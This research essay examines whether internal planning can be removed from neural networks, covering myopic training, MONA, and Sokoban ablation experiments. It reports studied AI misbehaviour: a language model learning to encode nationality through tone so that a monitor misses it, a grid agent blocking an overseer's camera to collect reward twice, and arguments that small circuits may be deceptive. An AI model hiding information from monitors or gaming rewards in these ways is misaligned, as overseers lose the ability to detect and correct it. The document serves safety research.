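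Results from complexity theory show that depth matters for planning. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problems they cannot solve include planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice in which each action leads to new states and rewards with given probabilities. But this result applies only to finding exact solutions as the problem grows without limit. It doesn't rule out a shallow network that plans a few moves ahead, or plans well enough to win most games.

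Limiting a network's depth does not remove all planning, and it also blocks long calculations that involve no search. A model that works backwards can solve the route-finding puzzle of Xu and colleagues without making any choices, yet language models trained only on final answers failed when the branches were long. A shallow network might therefore perform much worse for reasons unrelated to planning.

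The amount of reasoning that fits under a given depth cap also varies between models. After concerns about the reported looped design of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist said, in a statement quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, that the computation graphs of its current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. If so, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra's large gains in doing mathematics without written working. Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that a shallow model could learn some skills from a deeper model's outputs that it could not have learned alone. Anyone limiting depth would then also have to consider where the training data came from.

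Penalties on computation time or circuit size, which have similar effects, may not remove search from a system that has to handle varied tasks. The forum post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* considers tasks such as classifying an image using a set of labelled examples supplied with it. The fastest way to do such a task may be to train a small model on the examples, which is a search over possible models. The smallest circuit that can handle many such tasks may therefore contain a search, and the model it finds may behave deceptively. The post treats the smallest circuit as the fastest program, so its argument counts against a conjecture by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception.

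A commenter objected that the fastest program would store the results of the search, along with rules for identifying the task. The reply was that stored answers take up more room with every new task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. Even finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function seems hard to do faster than by step-by-step search. Another commenter noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, the smallest circuit for some single combined task is deceptive too. The case for search inside small circuits therefore depends on the informal argument about varied tasks, which is plausible but unproved.

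Memory raises the cap on sequential steps because it lets a network carry unfinished work forward. For a recurrent network, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the longest hidden chain grows with L + T, so every further token adds to it. If a system keeps unreadable notes from one session to the next, their analysis gives no limit. Wiping the memory after each step brings the cap back to what one run allows, but the Sokoban-playing ResNet shows signs of planning without any memory between moves. Wiping the memory also destroys information unrelated to planning in any task where the present input doesn't show everything, such as which cards are gone in a card game.

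### Penalising plans that a probe can read

A more direct approach would be to train a probe to detect plans and penalise the network whenever the probe succeeds. The training loss becomes

L = L_task + λA

where A is the probe's accuracy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Let the task loss be 1.0 for a network that plans and 1.3 for one that doesn't, let the probe's accuracy be 0.9 on a readable plan and 0.2 by guessing, and let λ be 1. A network with a readable plan has a total loss of 1.9. A network that gives up planning has 1.5. A network that plans as before, but in a code the probe can't read, has 1.2. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the hidden plan if it can find one. Retraining the probe as the network changes would catch some of these codes, but the network can keep changing too. At each layer, T82 holds 49,152 numbers in which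 to store a plan.

An experiment with written text shows that training can produce such a code. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the rewritten text alone. In their artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A second model monitored the text and penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions still depended on nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion.

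The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that a network can learn a code that a monitor misses, but not that the penalty caused it to. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used the hidden code. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training began. If hidden codes are hard for training to find, a penalty on readable plans might work better than the invented numbers suggest. The probe's score would be low whether or not the network had learned a hidden code.

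### Training without credit for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) comes closer than any other study to training a form of planning out of a network and measuring the effect on performance. It starts from the finding that a language model's activations at one token often contain information about later ones, and offers two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

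Pre-caching can arise because of how training assigns credit. A transformer processes every token with the same weights, but one can track separately what those weights do at each position. Let θᵢ stand for the weights as used at position i and ℓⱼ for the error in the prediction made at position j. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

The terms with j = i improve each prediction directly, while those with j > i change how the model processes token i to improve a later prediction. Myopic training leaves out the j > i terms. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but their errors no longer influence how the model computes those activations.

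Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap as the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. This has the same form as the suppression cost, but it concerns preparation for later tokens rather than internal planning. Myopic models learn under the restriction from the start, so the gap, unlike ablation, accounts for adaptation. In practice, Wu and colleagues estimate the gap by training one model myopically and one normally. They prove that myopic training reaches a truly myopic solution, but only under conditions on the loss that real networks don't satisfy.

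They first built a task in which preparation should matter. The model reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a marker z that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. At position n it has to output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

When the marker is 0, the correct output is the current number. When it is 1, the correct output is the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can compute each number's sine in its first layer as the number arrives, then add the ten stored sines in its second. But the sine of the current number is never part of the current output, so myopic training doesn't reward computing it at that step. A myopic model therefore has to compute all ten sines in one layer when the marker is 1.

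| Probability p that the sum is needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

Wu and colleagues divide each loss by p to make the rows comparable. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little, and they learned nothing useful at p = 1. Probes confirmed that the ordinary models store each sine in the first layer, even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten answers will need that sine.

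Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits without writing any intermediate steps. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. They also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. The padding helped the ordinary model, which apparently used the zeros as time to compute, much as the Sokoban network uses its circling, but it lowered the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Computing during a zero doesn't help predict the next zero, so myopic training didn't reward it, and the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

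The gap was much smaller for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from random weights on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. As a baseline, they trained a model of the same design whose only input is the current token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| No past context | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. It lowers the myopic model's loss by 1.93, or 94% as much, although that model never learns to prepare anything for later tokens. The breadcrumbs explanation therefore seems to account for most of what GPT-2 does. The myopic model predicts the first few tokens of a passage slightly better than the ordinary model, since all its computation goes toward the next token, but it falls behind as the passage goes on.

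Wu and colleagues also estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. They trained another model that reads the ordinary model's stored activations for past tokens but has to predict only the next one. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the preparation worsens those predictions very little.

Wu and colleagues trained the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, both ways on 10 million passages. From 70 million parameters upwards, the difference in loss grew with model size. They conclude that large models prepare for the future in a way that small ones don't.

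This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because Wu and colleagues didn't have enough data to train the Pythia models from random weights, so they started with models that had already gone through ordinary training. The myopic versions may have kept some of their earlier pre-caching, which would make the gap too small. Or they may have needed more training to recover from the change, which would make the gap too large, perhaps especially in large models that had relied more on pre-caching. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the models had few later tokens to prepare for.

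### What a myopic model can still plan

Myopic training removes the incentive to prepare for later tokens, but it does not restrict what the model computes for the current one. A model could compare five continuations in the forward pass for a single token and pick the best, and myopic training would reward this if it improved that token's prediction. A chess network such as T82 takes in one position and outputs one move, so it has no later predictions to prepare for. For such a network, myopic training would be the same as ordinary training, and the myopia gap would be zero no matter how far ahead the network looked.

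Myopic training can leave even look-ahead across several tokens in place. In Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" sentences, preparing the noun helps the model write "an" as its next token, so myopic training rewards that preparation.

Pre-caching also includes much that is not planning. In the artificial task, the stored sines are intermediate results rather than future actions, and the model compares no alternatives. The myopia gap therefore includes the value of some computation that isn't planning and leaves out planning within a single pass, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the suppression cost.

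Rofin and colleagues later used myopic training on other tasks and found a much larger gap. They trained small four-layer transformers on simple children's stories, using ten different random starts. The ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, a gap of 0.76, more than six times GPT-2's. These models are far smaller than GPT-2, so size alone can't determine the gap. The text was also different, and training was much shorter. Rofin and colleagues also seem to block the influence of later errors at a different point. Wu and colleagues still let later errors adjust the weights that prepare past activations for attention, whereas the method Rofin and colleagues describe doesn't let later errors adjust that preparation at all. This probably handicaps the myopic model more, and part of its loss may come from learning to use past tokens poorly.

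In another of their tasks, the model receives ten random tokens and must then output the token that most often followed "A". An ordinary two-layer model can use its first layer to mark each token that comes right after an "A" and its second to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next random token, so myopic training doesn't reward making them. The myopic model got the first answer right 76% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. Myopic training can thus make a two-step procedure unlearnable if the first step has no immediate use, even when neither step involves planning.

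Rofin and colleagues also identify a way for preparation to persist under myopic training, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns for immediate use at one position also appears at others, where it may help only later. Preventing this too requires separate weights for different parts of the text. When they used separate weights on a simpler version of the task, in which the answer is the most common token so far, the feature became harder to read during the random tokens.

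Finally, Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains why future tokens can be read from a model's activations. For about 14,600 features of Gemma-2-2B, they compared each feature's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. They then trained a simple map to predict tokens further ahead from the activations. The map relied less on features with mainly delayed effects than on those with immediate ones, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. If they are right, myopic training would leave most of this kind of look-ahead in place. But a future token can be readable without the model having planned it, so we learn little from the result about the rarer cases in which a model prepares a particular word.

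### Removing the reward for long strategies

MONA, the method tested in the loan experiment, also goes by the name of myopic training, but it acts on a larger scale. The letters stand for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's action at step t to increase

r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + …

so the action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, made without observing the outcome, of how useful the action is for the future:

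r_t + approval_t

MONA training stops rewarding an early action for setting up a later trick, unless the overseer approved of the action at the time. In the loan task, the MONA-trained model did not pass on the applicant's nationality through tone, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

A step in these experiments can be an entire text, and MONA doesn't limit how much the model plans within a step, either in its activations or in writing. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent may be able to understand and reason about a long-term trick without having any incentive to carry it out. *MONA* describes the aim as preventing reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In a 2025 podcast interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers,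 whether the method mainly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards rather than bad goals that a model develops by itself. Lindner agreed. Mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective are an example of the second problem.

The change in score under MONA also doesn't show how much performance a network would lose if its learned search were suppressed. In one test, an agent on a small grid has to push a single box into a hole while a camera watches. If it blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's published data, that the agent with ordinary training used this trick in 91.5% of cases and the agent with MONA never did. The MONA agent earned less reward because it didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the ordinary agent. In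 a programming task, MONA also lowered the measured reward but produced programs that did better on independent tests.

MONA can also keep an agent from learning useful strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, even if the agent's network is able to search. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it.

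Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low score to too little training, since these trial runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

Approval might encourage internal planning. In the interview, Filan raises researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer judges an action by imagining its consequences, so the agent earns approval by choosing actions whose imagined consequences look good. An agent that could work out those consequences inside its network would be better at this. MONA would then remove the reward for strategies the overseer can't follow, but reward the network for planning strategies the overseer can follow.

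## Experiments that could estimate the cost

No existing method removes all of a network's planning and nothing else, so an experiment on suppression has to measure both how much planning remains and how far the score falls. Many of the tools for this already exist, including a network whose planning procedure is largely mapped, tests for plans, tree searches that run on top of trained networks, and exact solvers for small puzzles. The five designs below combine such tools to estimate how systems would score without their internal planning. Where no study is named, the procedure is a proposal and the numbers are invented.

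### Switching both kinds of search on and off

The simplest experiment tests one trained network in four conditions: with and without an external tree search, each with its internal planning intact or disrupted. DRC(3,3), a network that plays Sokoban, suits this experiment because researchers can already disrupt its planning by clearing the path channels where it stores routes.

Researchers have also applied external search to Sokoban. Guez and colleagues guided a tree search with move probabilities from DRC(1,1), a smaller relative with one layer that runs once per move. The combination solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours. DRC(9,1), which has nine layers, solved 80% without tree search in under 48 minutes. *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021) reports that a single policy network with Monte Carlo tree search solved 179 of 225 previously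 unsolved puzzles, many of which needed plans of several hundred steps. Neither result shows how well the search would perform with a network that cannot plan. Guez and colleagues' figures also come from two different networks, so the 14-point difference does not measure the value of tree search.

A recurrent network needs a memory for every position in the search tree. The experimenter should save a copy of this memory with each position and, in the disrupted conditions, clear the path channels in every copy. Otherwise the network could carry a plan from one move to the next inside the tree.

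To check that planning is gone, the experimenter could repeat the probing and plan editing that Bush and colleagues used to find it. After a complete removal, a probe on the network should do no better than one that sees only the board, and editing any remaining traces should not steer the player. As a control, the experimenter would clear an equal number of channels that don't hold routes.

Suppose the disruption lowers performance by 30 points when the network plays alone and by 3 points when the tree search is on. The search then makes up for most of the loss, and a developer who keeps the search program might suppress internal planning with little loss of performance. If the disruption lowers performance as much with the search on, the search depends on the network's planning.

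The most likely failure is that the disrupted network produces nonsensical move probabilities, which misdirect the search. The search would then seem to depend on internal planning when it only depends on a working network. The control ablation would detect some of these cases. A very large search could hide the effect by solving every level regardless of the network, so the experiment needs several search budgets, some of them small. Even if everything works, this design only measures how much the search relies on internal planning, because the network has no chance to adapt.

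### Planting a planner

Researchers cannot easily judge a removal method on a network they only partly understand. They could calibrate it on a network in which they had installed a planner themselves. Let the network's score for action a be

s(a) = r(a) + g · q(a)

where r(a) comes from a part that only reacts to the current position, q(a) comes from a module that works out the consequences of each action a few moves ahead, and g is a switch. Setting g to 0 removes the planner and leaves everything else unchanged.

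Suppose the network solves 90% of levels with the planner and 60% without it, so the true loss is 30 points. A second researcher, who doesn't know where the module is, applies a removal method. If the score falls to 45%, the method has damaged something besides planning. If it falls only to 75%, some of the planning has probably survived. Even a score of exactly 60% could be a coincidence, because the method might have left half the planner intact and damaged some other ability. The researchers should therefore also check that the treated network makes the same moves as the network with g at 0.

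Two variants would serve as controls. One replaces the planner with a module of equal size that stores something else, such as which targets already have a box, and a good method should leave that module intact. The other contains two copies of the planner, to test whether the method misses a backup. In all versions, the builder should finish training the reactive part and freeze its weights before adding the planner. If the two parts learned together, the reactive part might learn some planning, and the switch would no longer remove all the planning.

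The Sokoban work suggests that such a test would expose errors. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to edit the player's planned steps and succeeded in at most 20.7% of cases. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues edited the channels for the player's steps directly and succeeded in 53.2% of cases. They think the probes had also given weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive behaviour. A researcher working with a planted planner would notice this mistake at once.

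A learned planner is likely to be messier than a planted one. In a network like T82, the look-ahead may consist of thousands of overlapping patterns. Testing on a planted planner can therefore rule out methods that fail, but a method that passes may still fail on a network like T82.

### Retraining after removal

The experimenter can give an ablated network time to adjust by training it further with the ablation in place, while tracking both its score and its plans.

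| | Plans stay absent | Plans return |
|---|---|---|
| Score recovers | The network has another way to play well, so suppression need not cost much | The network has rebuilt its planner, so the score says little about playing without one |
| Score stays low | Planning may be hard to replace, or the retraining was too short | The ablation probably damaged something else as well |

The old probes are not enough to tell the columns apart, because the network may store its new plans differently. The researchers would have to train new probes on every channel at each check, perhaps every million steps. The probes also need a baseline. Bush and colleagues label each square with what the player later does there, and those labels would be predictable even if the network had no plan and followed a simple rule, such as always pushing the nearest box. Comparing the probes with one that sees only the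 board guards against mistaking this predictability for planning, and so does editing the supposed plan.

A network that loses its memory for routes might learn to recompute the whole route at every move. Taufeeque and colleagues found something like this in their ResNet, which has no memory between moves. A probe on its activations predicts box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The plan improves from the early to the middle layers but not over successive moves, as one would expect if the network starts from scratch each time. A retrained DRC(3,3) that learned to do this would still be able to plan, even though it had lost its stored plans.

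The experiment needs an unablated copy of the network that gets the same amount of extra training, and another copy with the same number of non-path channels cleared. It should also include new networks trained with the ablation from the start, because weights that developed around a planner may be a poor starting point for learning to play without one. If the new networks do much better than the retrained ones, the retrained networks' low scores are due more to their earlier training than to the suppression itself.

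The most likely failure is that plans return in a form the tests don't detect. The result would then fall in the top left cell of the table, and suppression would seem to reduce performance less than it does.

### How much extra training buys the same score

A loss in percentage points is hard to interpret because it changes as training continues. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, DRC(3,3) led the ResNet by 66 points after 20 million training steps and by 3 points after a billion. A more useful measure might be the extra training a restricted network needs to catch up,

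M(s) = C₀(s) / C(s)

where C(s) is the least computation with which an unrestricted network reaches score s, and C₀(s) is the same for networks that cannot plan. M is 1 if suppression costs nothing and 10 if it makes training ten times as expensive.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained both designs for two billion steps and recorded their progress, which gives a rough example of the calculation.

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), easy levels | ResNet, easy levels | DRC(3,3), medium levels | ResNet, medium levels |
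|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The ResNet needs ten times as many steps as the DRC to solve 95.4% of easy levels, but only four times as many to solve 97.9%. It needs between five and ten times as many to match the DRC's 47.9% on medium levels. These step ratios are not quite values of M, because a step takes a different amount of computation in each network.

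These figures roughly measure the performance lost without recurrence and memory, not the performance lost without planning, because both networks plan. When both networks solve 95.4% of easy levels, they also do about equally well on medium levels, where the DRC solves 47.9% and the ResNet 50.0%. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern across many stages of training. If only one network could plan, we would expect it to do better on the harder levels.

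A proper experiment would train restricted and unrestricted networks at four or more sizes, all tuned with equal effort. Since no restriction is sure to remove all planning, it would use several of increasing strength, such as removing the memory, removing layers and clearing path channels during training. For each restriction, the researchers would measure how far ahead the network still plans, then plot M against that distance. If M rises steadily as the distance shrinks, the trend gives some idea of what M would be with no planning, though extrapolating that far would be risky.

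Removing layers also hampers long calculations that involve no planning, so the restricted networks should also learn a task such as keeping a running total. If they need ten times as much training there too, the extra training can't be attributed to the loss of planning. When Guez and colleagues allowed only 10,000 different training levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on those it had practised, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. A restricted network might therefore need more varied examples, and repeating the old ones would not be a substitute.

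If M stays about the same as networks grow, suppression carries a fixed training penalty. If M rises, the penalty is greater for larger networks. The restricted networks might also level off below the target score, in which case no amount of training within the tested range would make up for the missing planning. The obvious risk, which the ResNet illustrates, is that the restricted networks plan anyway, making the estimate of M too low.

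### Adding look-ahead

Adding planning to a network is easier than proving that none remains. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for adding it, called latent lookahead training, and illustrates the method with a small Sudoku. The first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3, but a later cell can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1. A transformer that fills in cells from left to right has to choose a number for the first cell before it has written anything about the later one.

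Before the model writes its answer, the method feeds the model's final activations back in as an extra input, runs the model again, and repeats this a set number of times. Each hidden step learns to predict one of the coming symbols. The steps can all exchange information, so a conclusion about a later cell can change the prediction for an earlier one. The model then writes only the first symbol and continues.

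Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from random weights on four kinds of puzzle. ProsQA asks which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a starting point. One comparison model received the same number of blank "pause" inputs, which let it do more computation but don't train it to predict the future.

| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
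| Ordinary | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| With pause inputs | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| With latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

The paper's introduction gives the improvement on 9×9 Sudoku as 15% to 35%. The test set for full Sudoku had 400 puzzles, so a gain of 23 points is far too large to be luck. The gain on mazes was only 6 more solved out of 200, which could easily be chance.

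Extra computation alone does not explain the Sudoku results. On the 4×4 puzzles, the two-layer model with 15 hidden passes reached 89%, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer using about as much computation reached 80.0%. Another variant ran the same hidden passes but trained only the last one to predict anything. It beat ordinary training but not the full method, so both the computation and the practice in prediction seem to help.

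The benefits nearly disappeared when Noci and colleagues added the method to pretrained language models. A half-billion-parameter model did no better at Sudoku and improved from 46.3% to at most 47.0% on school mathematics problems. They suggest that such models may already have learned to look ahead. If so, adding look-ahead would gain almost nothing, even if removing the look-ahead they had learned would do great damage. Another possible explanation is that brief fine-tuning is not enough to teach the skill.

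The earlier paper *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) shows more directly how much the gain depends on the starting point. Its agent has a learned model of its environment. Before each real move, the agent makes 19 imaginary moves in that model, up to five steps deep, and chooses what to try and when to start again from the present position. This falls between external and internal search, because people wrote the procedure that tracks the imaginary moves and summarises their results, but the agent learns how to use it.

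After 50 million steps of Sokoban, the agent solved 94.5% of levels. The same learning algorithm without the imaginary moves solved 56.7%, so planning appears to add about 38 percentage points. But in Guez and colleagues' experiments, DRC(3,3), which plans inside its activations, solved 93% after the same number of steps. Compared with that network, the added planning raises the solve rate by less than 2 points.

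Chung and colleagues also ran their agent inside the new set-up with no imaginary moves, and it did worse than the same algorithm in the ordinary game. Using this run as the baseline would overstate the gain from imaginary moves, because part of that gain would only offset a handicap the set-up introduced. A fair test needs a baseline outside the set-up and another that gets the same extra computation without look-ahead. It also needs to check whether the baseline already plans internally, since that is the most likely reason for a misleadingly small gain.

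The gain from adding planning, even when measured well, can differ greatly from the loss from suppressing it. Suppose the best network scores 20 with no planning, 80 with a little and 85 with a lot. Adding more planning to a network that has a little gains 5 points, but removing the planning it already has loses 60. If the scores were 20, 25 and 80 instead, the gain would be 55 and the loss 5. The two are sure to be equal only if the experiment starts from a network that does no planning and adds exactly as much as training would have produced by itself.

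### A protocol for the Sokoban network

Several of these designs can be combined in one experiment on DRC(3,3):

1. Train ten networks from different random starting weights for two billion steps each, and identify the path channels in each one. Taufeeque and colleagues have a simple automatic method, based on how well each channel predicts future moves, and have used it on four additional networks.
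2. Make two main copies of each network. Leave one intact and, in the other, clear all path channels before every run of the layers. This is stricter than clearing only what the channels carry over between moves, which still lets the network build a route during a move.
3. Make two further copies for the control. Clear a random set of path channels in one and the same number of other channels in the other.
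4. Train every copy for another 200 million steps with its channels still cleared.
5. Test each copy for plans, using new probes on all 96 channels and edits to whatever the probes find.
6. Let the two main copies play the same levels alone and with an external planner, which gives four arms.

The external planner would be a tree search that applies the exact rules of the game and uses the network's move probabilities. It must be limited to a small number of positions per move, such as 100, because a planner without a limit could examine every position in a level and would not need the network. No level has more than about 38 million positions, since four boxes can stand on the 64 squares inside the outer wall in at most 635,376 ways and the player can stand on any of the remaining 60.

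The levels need to be graded by how far ahead a solver must look, which existing measures don't quite capture. Guez and colleagues defined medium and hard levels by which networks had failed them, which mixes poor planning with other weaknesses. Taufeeque and colleagues published shortest solutions for the levels, but a long solution may consist of pushing boxes down empty corridors. A better grade would be the smallest number d for which a simple program solves the level by looking d pushes ahead. At each step, the program would examine every sequence of d pushes, choose the one that leaves the boxes closest to their targets, and make the first push in it, without returning to an earlier position. Levels with d = 1 need almost no foresight. In levels with a high d, the push that looks best at first leads to a trap that only becomes visible several pushes later.

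Invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Arm | Levels with d = 1 | Levels with d of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, alone | 98% | 75% |
| Intact, with external planner | 99% | 88% |
| Path channels cleared, alone | 96% | 50% |
| Path channels cleared, with external planner | 98% | 84% |

When the network plays alone, clearing the path channels lowers its score by 25 points on the demanding levels but only 2 on the easy ones, which suggests that clearing them removed foresight and little else. If the score on easy levels had also dropped by 25 points, general damage would be the better explanation. The control copies provide another test, since clearing other channels should lower the score much less than clearing an equal number of path channels. With the external planner on, clearing the path channels lowers the score on the demanding levels by only 4 points, because the planner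 adds 34 points to the cleared network and 13 to the intact one. An experimenter who only switched off the planner in the intact network would have measured a 13-point loss, which matches neither the 25-point loss nor the 4-point loss from clearing the channels.

The true performance drop could still be smaller than 25 points if someone can train a better network without planning, or larger if some planning survived in unlabelled channels.

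Chance also affects the scores. If a network solves a share p of m randomly chosen levels, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/m)

For 1,000 levels and a solve rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about one percentage point, so the true rate would usually lie within two points of the measured one. Testing a network on all 50,000 levels in the medium validation set would reduce the standard error to 0.13 points.

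Testing on more levels, however, only makes the estimate for one particular network more precise. The question is what a training method tends to produce, and two networks trained the same way can differ because they started from different random weights. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five networks of each design, and the DRC(1,1) networks varied widely and fluctuated strongly during training. If solve rates typically vary by 3 percentage points between networks trained the same way, a comparison based on a single network has an error of about 3 points no matter how many levels it plays. Averaging over n networks divides this error by √n, so ten networks would reduce it to about one point, the error that 1,000 levels give for a single network. Each additional network takes another two billion training steps, whereas testing on more levels takes very little compute.

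Comparing copies of the same network reduces the effect of differences between starting points. If one starting point produces a strong player, its intact and cleared copies will probably both benefit, so much of the advantage cancels out when their results are subtracted. The researchers should therefore calculate the loss separately for each of the ten networks and then average the losses. This doesn't work for networks of different designs, which have no common starting point.

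Differences in skill between research groups don't average out. Taufeeque and colleagues note that Chung and colleagues' own version of DRC(3,3) learned considerably more slowly than the original and levelled off at a lower score. If one group trained the unrestricted networks and another trained the restricted ones, researchers could mistake a similar gap for the cost of suppression.

### From puzzles to language models

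The Sokoban protocol relies on a program that can solve every level exactly. Even there, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a solver's effort is a poor predictor of how long the network needs to think. Most tasks that language models perform have no solver. Nobody can list the legal next steps in an essay or a conversation, or say how many alternatives a writer must consider to produce a good one. Researchers therefore cannot grade these tasks by how much look-ahead they require and check whether suppression reduces performance more on tasks that require more.

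The experiments could use puzzles written as text, such as Sudoku or ProsQA. But a grade based on one solving method is little help in judging a model that uses another, such as one that solves Xu and colleagues' route-finding puzzle by working backwards. A drop in performance on such puzzles also might not predict the drop in ordinary use, where models can often rely on knowledge instead of search.

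It is also much harder to show that planning has been removed from a language model than from a network that plays Sokoban. In Sokoban, a plan consists of where each box will go, so researchers know what to probe for. A language model might plan a particular word, the order of an argument or only a general tone. Removing the plans that researchers know how to detect would leave the others in place, so a small drop in performance could mean either that planning contributes little to performance or that most of it survived.

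The external planner has no exact counterpart either. Suppressing planning inside the model might also make its written reasoning worse. A separate program that tried several continuations and scored them would be closer to a tree search, but there is no reliable way to score most kinds of text.

The measure that transfers best to language models is probably the extra training needed for equal performance, because researchers can calculate a model's prediction error on any text. They could train small language models with and without a restriction such as myopic training, measure how much less computation an unrestricted model needs to match each restricted one, and check whether the ratio grows with size. The ratio would measure the restriction's whole effect on training, and how much of that effect is due to lost planning would remain uncertain. Training ten large models from different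 starting weights would be too expensive for most groups, and even the fine-tuning experiments of Noci and colleagues used only one random seed per model. Researchers could at least plant a small planner in a language model and test whether their removal methods work on text before trusting them to remove planning that a model learned on its own.
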